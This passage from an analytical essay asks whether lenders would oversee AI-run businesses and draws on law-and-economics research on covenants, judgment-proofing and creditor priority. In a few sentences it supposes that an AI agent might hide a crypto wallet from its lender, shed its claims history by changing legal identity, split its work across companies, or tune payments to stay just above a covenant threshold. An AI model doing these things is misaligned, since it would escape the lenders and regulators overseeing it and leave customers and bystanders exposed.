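Monitoring can also prevent bad decisions. Diamond's Nobel lecture, *Financial Intermediaries and Financial Crises* (2022), gives the hypothetical example of a borrower who wants to put the project's cash into a shady deal with a brother-in-law. A covenant could let the bank block the deal, but Diamond adds that such covenants are useful only if the lender can observe the transactions.

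### Warning other people

Triantis and Daniels (1995), in *The Role of Debt in Interactive Corporate Governance*, extend the argument beyond the lender. They use the term "managerial slack" for incompetence, lack of effort, empire building and excessive pay. Slack threatens everyone who depends on the company, including its workers and suppliers, and each of them sees a different part of it. A bank that handles the company's current account can see who pays the company, whom it pays and when payments start to run late. Tung adds that banks get this information more regularly than corporate boards do.

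A bank that dislikes what it sees can press the managers to change course, or it can leave by refusing further credit or calling in the loan. Triantis and Daniels are especially interested in banks that leave, because others may notice and help correct the problem even if the bank didn't try to. A large shareholder who can't easily sell might demand new managers, and a lender that specializes in troubled companies might offer to take the bank's place.

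They admit that the signal can mislead. A bank may leave to escape a bad bargain, react too late, or use its threat mainly to get better terms. The bank may also push the company toward excessive caution, and its duty of confidentiality can prevent it from explaining what it found.

The signal would probably be weaker still for a small AI-run business. American securities law makes public companies disclose most exits by important lenders, but a private business has no such duty, and its suppliers might not find out. The loan agreement could allow the lender to notify the payment processor and the compute provider when it stops lending.

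### Why AI-run businesses might be easier to oversee

None of this theory concerns software, but several features of an AI-run business could make a lender's job easier.

An AI agent acts mainly through messages, payments and commands to other programs, all of which can leave records. These records could meet Diamond's condition that the lender be able to observe transactions, if they are complete and the agent can't alter them.

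Monitoring also becomes cheaper if the lender's own software can read the records. If monitoring saves 20 percent of a loan's value, as in Diamond's example, a $10,000 review is worthwhile only for loans above $50,000. If software cuts the cost of a review to $500, that threshold falls to $2,500. These figures leave out the cost of keeping the bank honest. Many AI-run businesses will be small, so cheaper reviews could determine whether anyone monitors them.

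Cheaper monitoring could also make lenders fairer. When a lender can't afford to find out why a borrower broke a covenant, Diamond expects it to treat every breach as a default. With good records, the lender could base its response on why the breach happened.

Automatic limits, such as a bank blocking payments above $3,000, could also help because they don't rely on the threat of a penalty, as covenants ordinarily do. The penalties in Diamond's model are wasteful because they destroy a business that may have done nothing wrong. If the bank blocks a sensible purchase by mistake, the shop loses a sale or a few days, and a person can approve the payment later.

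The resource constraint thesis of Arbel and colleagues is that AI agents need money and computing power whatever their goals are. They add in a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that the law can make a registered company's use of these resources conditional on compliance. A lender could set similar conditions by contract.

Suppose an AI-run shop spends $2,000 a month on access to its model but can pay only half of that from sales, and a lender provides the other $1,000 each month. If the lender withholds the next payment, the agent can do only about half as much work, even if concern for reputation has no effect on its behavior. A human manager could work unpaid for a while, but an agent can't run without computing power. The lender's power would be greatest over businesses that lose money, to which Jensen's argument about spare cash applies least.

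A lender's power would be much weaker over an agent with other sources of support. The owner might pay the bill, or the agent might have a cryptocurrency wallet that the lender doesn't know about. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* describes OpenClaw bots, open-source agents that anyone can run on their own machine with any model they like. If the owner runs both the agent and the model at home, the lender may have no compute provider to call. The case for lender oversight is therefore strongest when the borrower is a registered company with its own accounts and contracts, and when the lender supplies a large part of its money. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* proposes registering agents, which could help a lender confirm which ones can bind the company.

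A lender can also act before harm happens, whereas a victim usually sues afterward. Suppose an agent wants to spend $40,000 on cheap electric heaters with no safety certificate. A lender that releases money only against purchase orders could refuse, perhaps because it expects stores and marketplaces to reject the heaters. Refusing would protect its loan and also keep dangerous heaters out of people's homes.

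### What the favorable view claims

On this view, a lender that monitors an AI-run business would reduce waste, fraud and reckless expansion, often well before the business failed. Many outsiders would benefit. Suppliers would be more likely to be paid, and customers who had paid in advance would be more likely to get their goods.

The published theory supports some parts of this claim better than others. Jensen, like Triantis and Daniels, writes directly about wasteful expansion. Fraud in Diamond's model is mainly a borrower hiding money from its lenders. The claim that lenders would also catch a business cheating its customers goes further, and depends on the cheating showing up in something they monitor, such as refunds or legal claims.

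Even on the favorable view, lenders also wouldn't replace safety law. In Hart's example, the best outcome maximizes B + V, which counts only payoffs to the entrepreneur and the investor. A decision that earned the two of them $80 and cost a stranger $300 would count as good. Product standards, consumer law and a right to compensation would still have to protect the stranger.

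## The case that lenders watch for repayment and not for harm

When a loan falls due, the lender receives the amount it is owed or the value of the company's assets, whichever is less, and the owner keeps anything left over. Neither payoff directly includes harm to outsiders. Such harm matters to the lender only if it reduces the value of the assets below the debt before the lender has collected, for example because customers leave or a court orders the company to pay damages.

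Even a bank that saw everything its borrower did, and could act immediately, would have no financial reason to stop harm that left the borrower's value (V) above its debt (D). The skeptical view therefore doesn't depend on lenders being lazy or callous.

### Harm that exceeds the company's assets

A company's owners normally risk only the money they put into it. This rule, called limited liability, lets people invest without risking their homes, but it also means a company can cause more harm than it can pay for.

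In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed how people behave when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000, because either would take everything they have. Such people may take up dangerous activities that they would avoid if they had to pay in full, and they may then take too little care. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

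Let x be the cost of taking care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, L the harm and y the assets of whoever causes it. Then:

- the best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)L;
- a risk-neutral business that must pay for every accident it causes, up to the limit of its assets, minimizes x + p(x)y.

If a business's assets, y, are smaller than the harm an accident would cause, L, the business takes too little care. Suppose $5,000 of product testing would cut a shop's chance of a $100,000 accident from 20 percent to 10 percent. The testing is worth doing because it prevents $10,000 of expected harm. But a shop with $30,000 of assets would save only $3,000 in expected liability, so it skips the tests.

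Shavell finds that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a business pays only if it failed to take proper care. If testing counts as proper care, a shop that tests is not liable. With assets of $30,000, the shop saves 20 percent of that amount, or $6,000, so it runs the tests. With assets of $20,000, it would save only $4,000 and would skip them again. An AI-run shop that rents its computing power and keeps little stock could easily be that small.

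Insurance could cover the rest of the harm, but a business with few assets has less reason to buy it. If a business with $30,000 in assets buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. Governments can require insurance or a minimum level of assets, as the Delaware draft does with its capital tests. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can also keep people with few assets out of worthwhile activities. Compulsory insurance can even make a business less careful if the insurer can't observe how careful the business is.

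An agent's records might help an insurer with that, but Pearson points out that premiums depend on past claims, which an agent might escape by changing its legal identity. An agent could also spread its work over many companies, so that losing one would do it little harm. Arbel and his co-authors reply that big companies don't split into millions of subsidiaries, because doing so would hamper their operations. Pearson doubts that software would face the same burden, and that doubt seems reasonable because a chatbot can already handle an incorporation.

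### Who gets paid first

When a company fails, a secured lender has the first claim on its collateral in most countries. Casey and Gurrea-Martinez (2026), in *Rethinking Priority Rules in Insolvency*, report that most insolvency systems treat tort victims, who have claims for wrongful injury, as ordinary unsecured creditors, alongside unpaid suppliers. Spain is an exception and gives them some priority. *A Sea Change in Creditor Priorities* describes another exception in maritime law, which has long ranked people who became creditors against their will ahead of secured lenders.

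The usual ranking of creditors is hardest on people who never chose to deal with the company. A supplier that learns that a shop has pledged all its assets can raise its prices or ask for cash, but someone whose house burns down because of a faulty heater next door had no chance to set terms beforehand. Large damages awards, which are common in the United States, help only partly. They increase the victim's share of whatever the unsecured creditors divide, but there may be nothing left to divide if the lender's collateral covers everything the company owns.

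Bebchuk and Fried (1996), in *The Uneasy Case for the Priority of Secured Claims in Bankruptcy*, argued that paying secured lenders in full before anyone else distorts the deals between borrowers and lenders. As Casey and Gurrea-Martinez summarize it, the borrower and the lender get a larger share of the value at the expense of people who can't adjust their terms. Bebchuk and Fried also observed that secured lenders tend to monitor the value of their collateral rather than the firm's conduct. A lender with a claim on an AI-run shop's stock might count the boxes in the warehouse every month but never read the agent's replies to complaints.

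The ranking may also affect how companies finance themselves. Buccola and Macey (2021), in *Claim Durability and Bankruptcy's Tort Problem*, argue that it encourages firms to rely too heavily on secured debt and to discount the interests of people they might harm. In Che and Spier's model (*Strategic Judgment Proofing*, 2008), an entrepreneur takes on secured debt to keep assets away from future victims, and borrows more than is good for society.

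Che and Spier also conclude that, for a given amount of borrowing, secured debt gives the entrepreneur more reason to take care than lower-ranking debt or outside shareholders would, which complicates the skeptical case. A plausible explanation is that a well-protected lender charges less, so the owner has more to lose in an accident.

Defenders of secured lenders' priority add that cheaper credit helps companies survive and that monitoring by these lenders makes insolvency less likely, which also benefits victims. Casey and Gurrea-Martinez would keep this priority as the default, with limited exceptions for vulnerable creditors who would otherwise have no protection.

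### A worked example

Suppose a firm owes 100 to a secured lender with a claim on all its assets. If the firm is careful, it ends up with assets of 130 for certain. If it is reckless, it has a 90 percent chance of ending up with 150 and a 10 percent chance of an accident that leaves it with 100 and does 500 of harm to outsiders. The table shows what each party can expect.

| | Careful | Reckless |
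|---|---|---|
| Lender | 100 | 100 |
| Owner | 30 | 45 |
| Injured outsiders | 0 | −50 |
| Society as a whole | 130 | 95 |

The owner's expected 45 is a 90 percent chance of keeping 50. Outsiders face a 10 percent chance of 500 in harm, an expected loss of 50, and they recover nothing because the lender takes the remaining 100. Recklessness makes the owner 15 better off and society 35 worse off, but it doesn't affect the lender.

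An agent instructed to maximize the owner's profit would choose the reckless course, and the lender would have no financial reason to object, even if it read every record the agent produced. Cheap monitoring is one of the main reasons to expect lenders to oversee AI-run businesses well, but it would not change the outcome in this case.

The lender is indifferent only because the accident leaves enough to repay it. If the accident left 80, the lender could expect 98 if the business was reckless and 100 if it was careful. It gets no share of the 150, so it would prefer care. It might therefore ban the reckless project to save itself 2, which would also prevent 50 of expected harm to strangers. If software cut the cost of checking to 0.5, the check would pay for itself. A lender trying to protect its loan could therefore protect strangers too, provided the harm to them also threatens repayment.

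However, the owner could buy the lender's permission. Suppose the owner offers an extra 5 if the reckless project succeeds. The lender can then expect 102.5, and the owner can expect 40.5. Both do better than under the careful plan, but the outsiders, who have no part in the negotiation, still face an expected loss of 50. Lenders often charge a fee for waiving a covenant, so this bargain would not look unusual. A lender might still refuse because it distrusts the owner's estimate of the odds or fears for its reputation.

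### Which harms reduce repayment

Fraud on the lender has the closest link to repayment. If an agent reports sales that never happened or pledges the same inventory to two lenders, a lender may lose its money, so it has a strong reason to look for such fraud. Looking for it may also help customers, for instance if the false sales figures hide orders that the shop never shipped.

Mistreating customers can threaten repayment through refunds, reversed charges and lost sales. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) studied 40 penalties that British regulators announced against listed companies or their subsidiaries between 2001 and 2011. When the misconduct had hurt customers or investors, the company's shares fell by an average of 2.62 percent over three days, after adjusting for market movements. When it had hurt third parties, as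 with lapses in money-laundering controls, the share price didn't change significantly. Across all 40 cases, the damage to reputation was nearly nine times the financial penalties.

This pattern fits the skeptical view, since investors punished companies for harming people they traded with but not for harming anyone else. However, the sample included only 14 cases of harm to third parties, and most of the companies were financial firms. Armour and colleagues also measured shareholders' losses, and a large company whose shares fall by 2.62 percent can usually still repay its debts. An AI-run shop with few assets to spare might not survive losing its regular customers, so its lender could have more reason to care about them than a large company's lender would.

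Fines make some harm to strangers a credit risk, but the lender discounts them heavily. Suppose a regulator catches one violation in ten and imposes a $20,000 fine, so the expected fine is $2,000 per violation. If the shop's assets exceed its debt by $30,000, the owner would bear the whole fine and the lender would still collect in full. Creditors also had less reason to limit pollution when a bankrupt company could escape its duty to clean up, as Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) explain in *Environmental Liabilities, Borrowing Costs, and Pollution Prevention Activities*.

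Many harms are too widely spread or too slow to affect the loan. If a shop overcharges 50,000 people by $2 each, it takes $100,000, but few of them will complain about $2. If a product causes illness ten years after the sale, a lender with a two-year loan will have collected its money long before anyone sues. A long-term lender, or one that expects to lend to the same business repeatedly, has more reason to worry about slow harm.

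Some harm makes repayment more likely, as when an AI-run shop refuses refunds to get back above the minimum coverage ratio its loan requires. Those customers can at least dispute the charges. But if the AI stopped paying for safe disposal of returned batteries and put them in the trash, the risk of fire would fall on waste workers and neighbors, who would never appear in the shop's refund figures. A lender that looked only at the accounts would see the lower costs as an improvement.

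### Reasons to keep quiet

A lender that discovers harm may also lose money by revealing it. Suppose a shop has $60,000 of cash and stock, owes its lender $50,000, and has secretly overcharged its customers by $40,000. If the customers don't find out, the lender can expect full repayment. If the lender tells them and they reverse the charges before it can seize the cash, only $20,000 remains and the lender loses $30,000. The lender would do better to sweep the cash, call in the loan quietly and leave the customers to discover the overcharging themselves.

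The Second Circuit's *In re Sharp International Corp.* (2005) concerns a bank that allegedly did something similar. Sharp imported watches and pens. Its controlling owners, three Spitz brothers, inflated its sales to obtain loans and then looted the company. For the 1999 financial year, they reported sales of $118.1 million when actual sales were about $19 million.

State Street, a bank that had given Sharp a $20 million credit line, began to suspect fraud in the summer of 1998, although Sharp was up to date with its payments. The bank monitored Sharp closely and effectively, telephoning its customers, hiring financial investigators and checking 18 supposed customers, one of which had been out of business since 1991.

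According to the complaint, State Street then asked Sharp to find new lenders and use their money to repay it. State Street ignored calls from the investors considering the new loan, and gave Sharp the written consent it needed to borrow from them. In March 1999 those investors lent $25 million, of which about $12.25 million went to State Street, and the looting continued until October.

Sharp, by then under a bankruptcy trustee, sued State Street to recover the repayment and the money looted after the bank discovered the fraud. The Second Circuit assumed that the allegations were true and still upheld the dismissal. It held that under New York law, a bank that owes no special duty to the victim may protect itself by "sitting tight, and being quiet". The judges admitted that the bank's conduct seemed "repugnant" in one respect, but noted that the bank had a duty to its own shareholders.

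The victims in this case were the company itself and other lenders, who could at least investigate before they lent. A shop's customers would have less chance to protect themselves, and the lender would usually owe them no special duty either. Sharp may not be the only such case. A complaint described by the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York alleges that noteholders learned of a fraud at the finance firm IIG and got their money back in 2017 as the firm found new victims.

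A lender that ignores warning signs can lose its security when the collateral belongs to the borrower's victims. Mintz's *Turning A Blind Eye Cost Lender Hundreds Of Millions Of Dollars* (2016) describes the case of Sentinel, a cash management firm that improperly pledged its customers' assets as collateral for loans. The Seventh Circuit held that the lender had seen enough that it should have investigated. Because it hadn't, its $300 million secured claim became an almost worthless unsecured one. A lender to an AI-run business that holds customers' deposits would therefore have good reason to check whose money it was accepting as collateral. A lender would not face the same risk if its borrower pledged only its own property and harmed people in some other way.

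## Whether creditors change how companies are run

The arguments for and against lender oversight both assume that a lender can change what its borrower does. Economists have tested this by studying thousands of American companies that broke financial covenants, mostly between the mid-1990s and 2009. Those companies then invested less, employed fewer people and dismissed more chief executives, and lenders seem to have caused at least part of the change. It is much less clear that this made anyone outside the companies safer. Many lenders have since given up some of the rights that gave them this influence.

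### Comparing companies on either side of a threshold

Companies that break covenants are usually in decline, and a declining company may cut spending or replace its managers regardless of what its lender does. A simple comparison of violators with other companies would therefore exaggerate the lender's influence.

Covenant thresholds offer a way around this problem, because a company's finances tend to weaken gradually while its lender's rights change all at once. Suppose two companies have each promised to keep a net worth of at least $100 million. One has $101 million and the other has $99 million. Their prospects are about the same, but only the second company's lender has gained the right to demand repayment. If the second company then cuts its investment sharply and the first doesn't, the lender's new power is the most likely reason. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression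 discontinuity design.

Chava and Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, used the design to study capital spending. In simplified form, they estimated:

investment = a + b × violation + f(distance from the threshold) + other factors

Here "violation" is 1 for a company that has crossed the threshold and 0 for any other. The smooth function f allows for investment falling steadily as a company's finances get worse, so b measures only the sudden change at the threshold.

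Chava and Roberts studied loans from 1994 to 2005 with a covenant on either net worth or the current ratio, which is short-term assets divided by short-term debts. They chose these two because loan agreements define them similarly, whereas "debt" in a leverage covenant can mean many things. About a third of the companies crossed a covenant threshold at some point. Afterward, their quarterly investment fell by about 1 percent of their capital, a 13 percent drop from its earlier level. The result was nearly identical when Chava and Roberts kept only the observations close to a threshold.

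Chava and Roberts inferred violations by comparing company accounts with the thresholds in a loan database, so they could miss a threshold that the bank had already loosened. This could be common. Ferreira, Ferreira and Mariano (2018), in *Creditor Control Rights and Board Independence*, cite research in which companies renegotiated their credit agreements every nine months on average. In another study they cite, about half of the contracts would have been in violation if lenders had not relaxed the original covenants. Counting compliant companies as violators would normally make the lender's effect look smaller than it is.

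Managers can also adjust the accounts to stay just above a threshold. Companies on either side of it might then differ in how skilled or honest their managers are. Chava and Roberts controlled for unusual accounting entries that can indicate manipulation, but these controls probably miss some of it. The problem could be worse with AI-run borrowers, since an agent that knows the threshold could check every payment and refund against it.

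Finally, the design measures what happens after a breach and reveals little about how managers change their behavior to avoid one. *Financial Covenants, Firm Financing, and Investment* (Adler, 2025) models both effects. In the model, companies bear costs when they try to avoid breaching their covenants, yet total investment is 4.7 percent higher than without covenants. Covenants tied to earnings help most in industries whose assets make poor collateral, and many AI-run businesses could have such assets. These results come from a model, however, and nobody can observe the same economy without covenants to check them.

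### Where the cuts fall

The fall in investment varies widely between borrowers. The table gives the fall in quarterly investment after a violation, as a percentage of the company's capital, in three comparisons by Chava and Roberts.

| Larger response | Fall | Smaller response | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to the lender | 1.7 | Long-standing borrower | 0.2 |
| One lender | 2.3 | Large group of lenders | 0.3 |
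| Large cash holdings | 2.1 | Small cash holdings | 0.2 |

The difference in cash holdings fits Jensen's argument that managers with spare cash tend to waste it. The difference between one lender and many has at least two explanations. Chava and Roberts suggest that borrowing from a large group already disciplines managers, which leaves less for the lenders to correct. A single lender can also act more easily than a group of thirty, which has to agree first. A typical AI-run shop would probably be new to its only lender but short of cash, so the table doesn't support a clear prediction about it.

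Chava and Roberts also interviewed several experienced commercial lenders. Some said they "advised" borrowers to reduce investment after a violation, or steered them away from growth and toward more reliable short-term income. Chart House Enterprises, a restaurant company, reported in a 2003 filing that its lenders had waived two covenant breaches and that it was postponing major remodeling of its restaurants until further talks with them. Chava and Roberts warn against treating lower investment as either good or bad, because a lender can block a wasteful project or a profitable one.

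Companies also borrow less after violating a covenant. Roberts and Sufi (2009) report in *Control Rights and Capital Structure* that companies went from adding debt worth 0.8 percent of their assets each quarter to paying off 0.25 percent within two quarters of a violation. Borrowing stayed lower for more than two years.

Company-wide figures can't show whether the cuts removed waste. *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms* (Ersahin, Irani and Le, 2019) therefore used confidential census records on individual plants, shops and offices from 1996 to 2009. Companies that violated a covenant cut employment by 4.0 percentage points compared with similar companies that hadn't. The cuts reached 9.3 points at sites outside the company's main industry and 10.7 points at unproductive sites, and companies were more likely to close both kinds. They also made especially large cuts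 to the chief executive's recent projects and to sites near the chief executive's childhood home, which earlier research found managers tend to favor.

Ersahin and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that lenders reduce waste, but they found this effect only where the main lenders had experience in the borrower's industry. A bank that has lent to bookshops for decades might recognize a badly run bookshop, but it would have little experience of how one fails when an AI agent runs it.

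Employees are outsiders too, since they neither own the company nor lend to it, and they often lose from these changes. In *Do Creditor Rights Increase Employment Risk?*, Falato and Liang (2016) used the threshold design and found that companies cut about 10 percent of their workforce in the year of a violation. The chance of a layoff rose by about three percentage points, from a normal rate of 9 percent, so voluntary departures can't explain the whole fall. Their estimate is more than twice as large as that of Ersahin and colleagues, who used different employment data. The two studies agree on the direction of the effect, but its size remains uncertain.

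Falato and Liang also found that cuts were deeper where unions were weak, and more than twice as deep in recessions, when workers had fewer other jobs to go to. The lenders may only have wanted to protect their loans, but they did so partly at the expense of workers, who had no say in the loan agreement.

American workers form a union at a workplace by majority vote, so Falato and Liang could compare companies where the union narrowly won with companies where it narrowly lost. Between 1985 and 2010, companies paid higher interest on loans they took out within two years of a union victory. Lenders evidently regard employees' bargaining power as a risk and charge more for it. They might do the same if customers or neighbors of an AI-run business gained stronger rights against it.

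### Who runs the company afterward

Lenders can also influence who makes a company's decisions. In *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, Nini, Smith and Sufi (2012) examined the filings of American nonfinancial public companies from 1996 to 2008. Each year, between 10 and 20 percent of the companies reported violating a financial covenant. After a violation, acquisitions, capital spending and payments to shareholders fell, and more chief executives left.

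For the 2009 draft by Nini and colleagues, a computer program searched each filing for the word "covenant" and then for nearby terms such as "viol" and "waiv". It found about 90 percent of the violations in a sample that the researchers checked by hand. This method relies on companies to report their violations, but the researchers don't have to guess them from accounts. The draft covers 8,945 companies and 4,412 new violations, meaning violations by companies that had reported none in the previous four quarters.

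Most of the companies that violated a covenant were not close to collapse. About 7 percent dropped out of the data within a year because of financial distress, compared with 3 percent of other companies. When Digital Generation Systems broke a leverage covenant in 2005, its lenders granted a waiver. In return, they cut its credit line from $15 million to $4.5 million, raised its interest rate by one percentage point and halved its limit on capital spending. The company had very strong cash flow the following year.

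Before a covenant violation, about 1.5 percent of companies forced out their chief executive each quarter. The rate rose above 3 percent in the quarter of the violation and to nearly 4 percent in the next. After controlling for performance, Nini and colleagues found that a violation had about twice the effect on forced departures of a very large fall in cash flow. Most chief executives still kept their jobs, and the figures on them cover only about 1,500 large and medium-sized companies in a Standard & Poor's index. Companies also hired far more turnaround specialists, who reorganize troubled businesses and sometimes run them for a while.

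Boards also change after a covenant violation. In a study of 597 companies, Ferreira and colleagues found that the number of independent directors rose by about 24 percent. The new directors generally joined the existing ones instead of replacing them. They were much more likely than other directors to hold positions at companies that borrowed from the same banks. Companies that appointed them paid less to shareholders and reduced their operational risk.

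Ferreira and colleagues say their evidence doesn't settle whether banks were choosing the directors. A company might pick a director who knows its bank in order to negotiate better. Directors still owe their duties to shareholders, and a bank that openly takes control risks legal trouble, so it has reasons to keep its influence informal. Banks may not be causing the dismissal of chief executives either, since a board could use a covenant breach as the occasion for a dismissal it already wanted.

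Whatever the mechanism, investors seem to have gained after companies violated their loan covenants. Cash flow had been falling for five quarters before the violation, then rose by 5 percent of assets, on an annual basis, in the three quarters after it. Shares outperformed comparable investments by about 5 percent a year. Nini and colleagues tested whether the companies were simply recovering from a low point, as companies often do, and concluded that this couldn't explain the improvement. Ersahin and colleagues note that a 1993 study instead put the cost of a violation at 1.2 to 2 percent of the value of a company's shares. The more recent evidence covers far more companies and seems more convincing.

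Cash flow and share prices both measure value to investors. If a company raised its cash flow by closing a plant that lost money, its shareholders and lenders would benefit. They would also benefit, at least for a while, if it stopped maintaining its safety equipment, and the two changes would look the same in both measures.

### Operating losses

Karolyi and Sedunov's study, which they summarize in *Operating Risk and the Rights of Lenders to Control It*, comes closest to measuring harm. They tested whether lenders make a company's operations safer as well as its finances. They built measures of operational risk for 11 industries, including airlines, healthcare, mining, oil and gas, and utilities, and compared companies that had just breached a financial covenant with companies that had just avoided a breach. A breach reduced the probability of operating problems within a year by as much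 as 10 percent.

Karolyi and Sedunov think lender control reduces risk by more than they measured. A covenant violation usually makes borrowing more expensive, which can tempt managers who own shares to gamble on a recovery. If some did, their gambling offset part of the reduction in risk that lenders caused. The effect was stronger where outsiders found the borrower's performance hard to judge, where lenders could coordinate more easily, and where lenders expected to lose more in a default.

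This supports the favorable view, because operating failures often hurt people outside the company. Karolyi and Sedunov illustrate operating losses with two examples. BP lost $17.2 billion after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster in 2010, which killed 11 workers and polluted the Gulf of Mexico. The mining company Freeport-McMoRan lost $13.9 billion in 2008, which they attribute to falling metal prices and a difficult acquisition. A lender that reduces operating losses might therefore be preventing accidents or bad acquisitions, and the measure doesn't show how much of each.

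A result from Ersahin and colleagues weakens the favorable reading. They also measured each site's risk by how much results such as operating margins varied. After a covenant violation, companies cut jobs and investment at risky sites, but almost only at those that were also unproductive. A factory that earned a steady profit while polluting a river wouldn't count as risky by this measure, because its margins would hardly vary.

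### Whether lenders still insist on control

Most of this evidence predates the spread of covenant-lite loans, which lack regular financial tests. *Contracting Costs, Covenant-Lite Lending, and Reputational Capital* describes a "significant weakening in lender control rights".

Other protections have weakened in the agreements that Hwang and colleagues collected, all for bank loans of more than $50 million to public companies. In 2011, 60 percent of borrowers had accepted limits on deals between the company and its insiders, compared with just over 20 percent in 2021. These limits can stop a manager from selling company property cheaply to a relative's business, for instance. An AI-run company could need them if its owner also controlled its suppliers.

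Some protections remain but have become weaker. Nearly every agreement still gives lenders a right to meet the company's managers or inspect the business, but the share of borrowers whose lenders could meet managers at any time fell from 23 to 14 percent. Agreements also more often require lenders to pay for their own visits.

The definition of earnings has also become more generous. An "add-back" is an item that a borrower may add to its earnings under the agreement. Suppose a company has $50 million of debt and earned $8 million this year. Its leverage is 6.25, which breaches a limit of 5.75. If the agreement lets it add $1 million of savings that it expects to make later, its earnings become $9 million and its leverage falls to about 5.56, so it passes the test even though its cash hasn't changed. Hwang and colleagues found that the share of borrowers with add-backs affecting what they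 must disclose rose from just over 10 percent to 33 percent.

Hwang and colleagues interviewed lawyers to find out why lenders had accepted these changes. The lawyers blamed competition among lenders. In 2013, the US Federal Reserve issued guidance meant to make banks control risky borrowers more carefully, and some banks stopped lending to those borrowers altogether. Hedge funds, private equity funds and other lenders outside bank regulation took their place and won business by asking for fewer covenants. The guidance was no longer effective by 2017, but by then these lenders were well established. This explanation rests on interviews, but it suggests that if only some lenders have to supervise AI-run businesses, those businesses can borrow from the others.

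Banks have also sold more of the loans they arrange, which reduces their reason to monitor. Suppose a bank arranges a $100 million loan, keeps 5 percent and sells the rest. A $200,000 review that would prevent $2 million of expected losses is well worth its cost to the lenders as a group, but the bank would pay $200,000 to save itself $100,000. It might still do the review if the other lenders shared the cost or if it feared for its reputation.

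Many of the buyers are collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), which buy small pieces of many loans and issue securities paid from the loan payments. Securitization spreads the risk of any one default, but it leaves investors with little reason to study any one borrower. McClane (2020) examines the erosion of covenants together with the growth of CLOs and the change in creditors' incentives. For a lender with thousands of tiny loans to AI-run shops, selling them in bundles would be an obvious way to raise money. The buyers would probably see average default rates but not what each agent was doing.

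Private credit, in which a fund lends directly to a company instead of buying part of a loan that a bank has arranged, could work differently. A fund that keeps the whole loan gets the full benefit of monitoring it, which gives the fund a motive to keep its covenants. Chava and Roberts found the largest cuts in investment at companies with a single lender. But the lawyers whom Hwang and colleagues interviewed named direct lending as one of the causes of weaker covenants, because these funds compete for borrowers too.

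The decline isn't universal. Between 2011 and 2020, 15 borrowers in Hwang and colleagues' data let a lender send a non-voting observer to board meetings, and another 14 agreed to it in 2021 alone. Compass's banks also used their covenants forcefully in 2025 and 2026. Lenders can still exercise this kind of control after a serious breach, but fewer of them have the contractual right to do so early.

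Even lenders with strong covenants may not enforce them consistently. *Benign Neglect of Covenant Violations* raises the possibility that how strictly a bank enforces covenants depends on its own finances as well as the borrower's, with better-capitalized banks being more lenient. If so, two AI-run shops that behaved identically could face different discipline because one shop's bank had a bad year.

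### Lenders with enough collateral

Collateral gives lenders another reason to be less vigilant. Jang (2025), in *Senior Lender Monitoring and Bankruptcy Inefficiency*, collected the terms of 887 loans to 290 large American companies that filed for bankruptcy between 2007 and 2022, and followed the loans for up to five years before each filing. More than half of the companies had a covenant relaxed as they got into trouble.

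The banks also changed what they measured. About 70 percent of the companies had a covenant on their overall debt or their ability to pay interest five years before bankruptcy, but only 40 percent did by the time they filed. Conditional, or "springing", covenants became more common, as did covenants on cash, collateral and other narrower measures. A limit on total debt can give everyone with a claim on the company an early warning, while a test of the bank's own collateral is mainly useful to the bank.

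To find out why banks did this, Jang used companies' bankruptcy filings, which estimate what their assets would fetch in a quick sale. When this estimate exceeded the debt owed to the most senior lenders, the odds that a company had kept its broad debt covenants throughout were about 43 percent lower. The obvious explanation is that a bank has little to gain from paying for close supervision if it will get its money back anyway.

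At companies that switched from broad debt covenants to springing ones, which loosened supervision, unsecured creditors recovered about 11 percentage points less of what they were owed than at companies that kept the broad covenants. Secured lenders' recoveries hardly changed. Injured customers and neighbors are usually unsecured creditors, so they would probably recover less too, although most unsecured creditors in cases like these are suppliers and bondholders.

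Jang doesn't claim that the weaker covenants caused the losses. Banks that relax their covenants may differ from other banks in ways that also affect bankruptcy, for instance by pushing harder for expensive new loans to the bankrupt company. The estimates of asset values also date from the bankruptcy, after the bank had made its decisions about monitoring. And because every company in the sample failed, the data can't show how often a relaxed covenant gave a company time to recover. Still, the pattern is what the skeptical view predicts, and it is consistent with Karolyi and Sedunov's finding that lenders reduce operating risk more when they expect to lose more.

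This suggests that a well-protected lender could supervise an AI-run business poorly. A lender with less collateral would have more reason to read the agent's records, but it would also charge more or refuse to lend.

### What carries over to an AI-run business

The evidence on spending probably applies best to AI-run businesses. When a lender refuses further credit or sweeps cash out of an account, the business has less to spend, whether a person or an AI agent runs it. The effect could be stronger than at Digital Generation Systems, which still had $4.5 million of credit and could appeal to other lenders.

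The evidence on chief executives is harder to apply, because dismissing one both puts someone else in charge and warns other managers that they could lose their jobs. None of these studies separates the two effects. A lender could have an AI agent replaced, but if the new agent used the same model with the same instructions, it would probably make the same mistakes. A turnaround specialist brings different experience, so the closest equivalent might be to put a person in charge. The warning may have no effect on an agent, but it could affect the human owner, who has money at stake and can change the agent's instructions.

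These findings may also not apply to small companies. Nini and colleagues left out companies with less than about $5 million of assets, and the typical loan in Chava and Roberts's data was for $20 million or more. At that scale, a bank can afford to assign a loan officer and hire consultants. A lender to a small AI-run shop would have to rely on automatic limits and software, and nobody has shown that these produce the selective cuts that Ersahin and colleagues found. An automatic limit might cut all spending by the same proportion, including refunds and product testing.

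If the shop had employees, they would still be exposed to cuts. Andon Market does employ people, and an agent trying to restore a coverage ratio could reduce their hours within minutes of a bad monthly test. Human managers are sometimes slow to dismiss people they know. Ersahin and colleagues treat this delay as a cost to shareholders, but it can also give workers time to find another job.

The most important limit of these studies is that they cover only violations of financial covenants, so the lenders were responding to companies whose results had already worsened. A company that made good profits by cheating its customers would usually have passed its covenant tests, so it would not be counted as a violator. The studies therefore can't show how a lender would respond if a profitable borrower broke a promise about its conduct.

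## Whether lenders act on harm that does not threaten repayment

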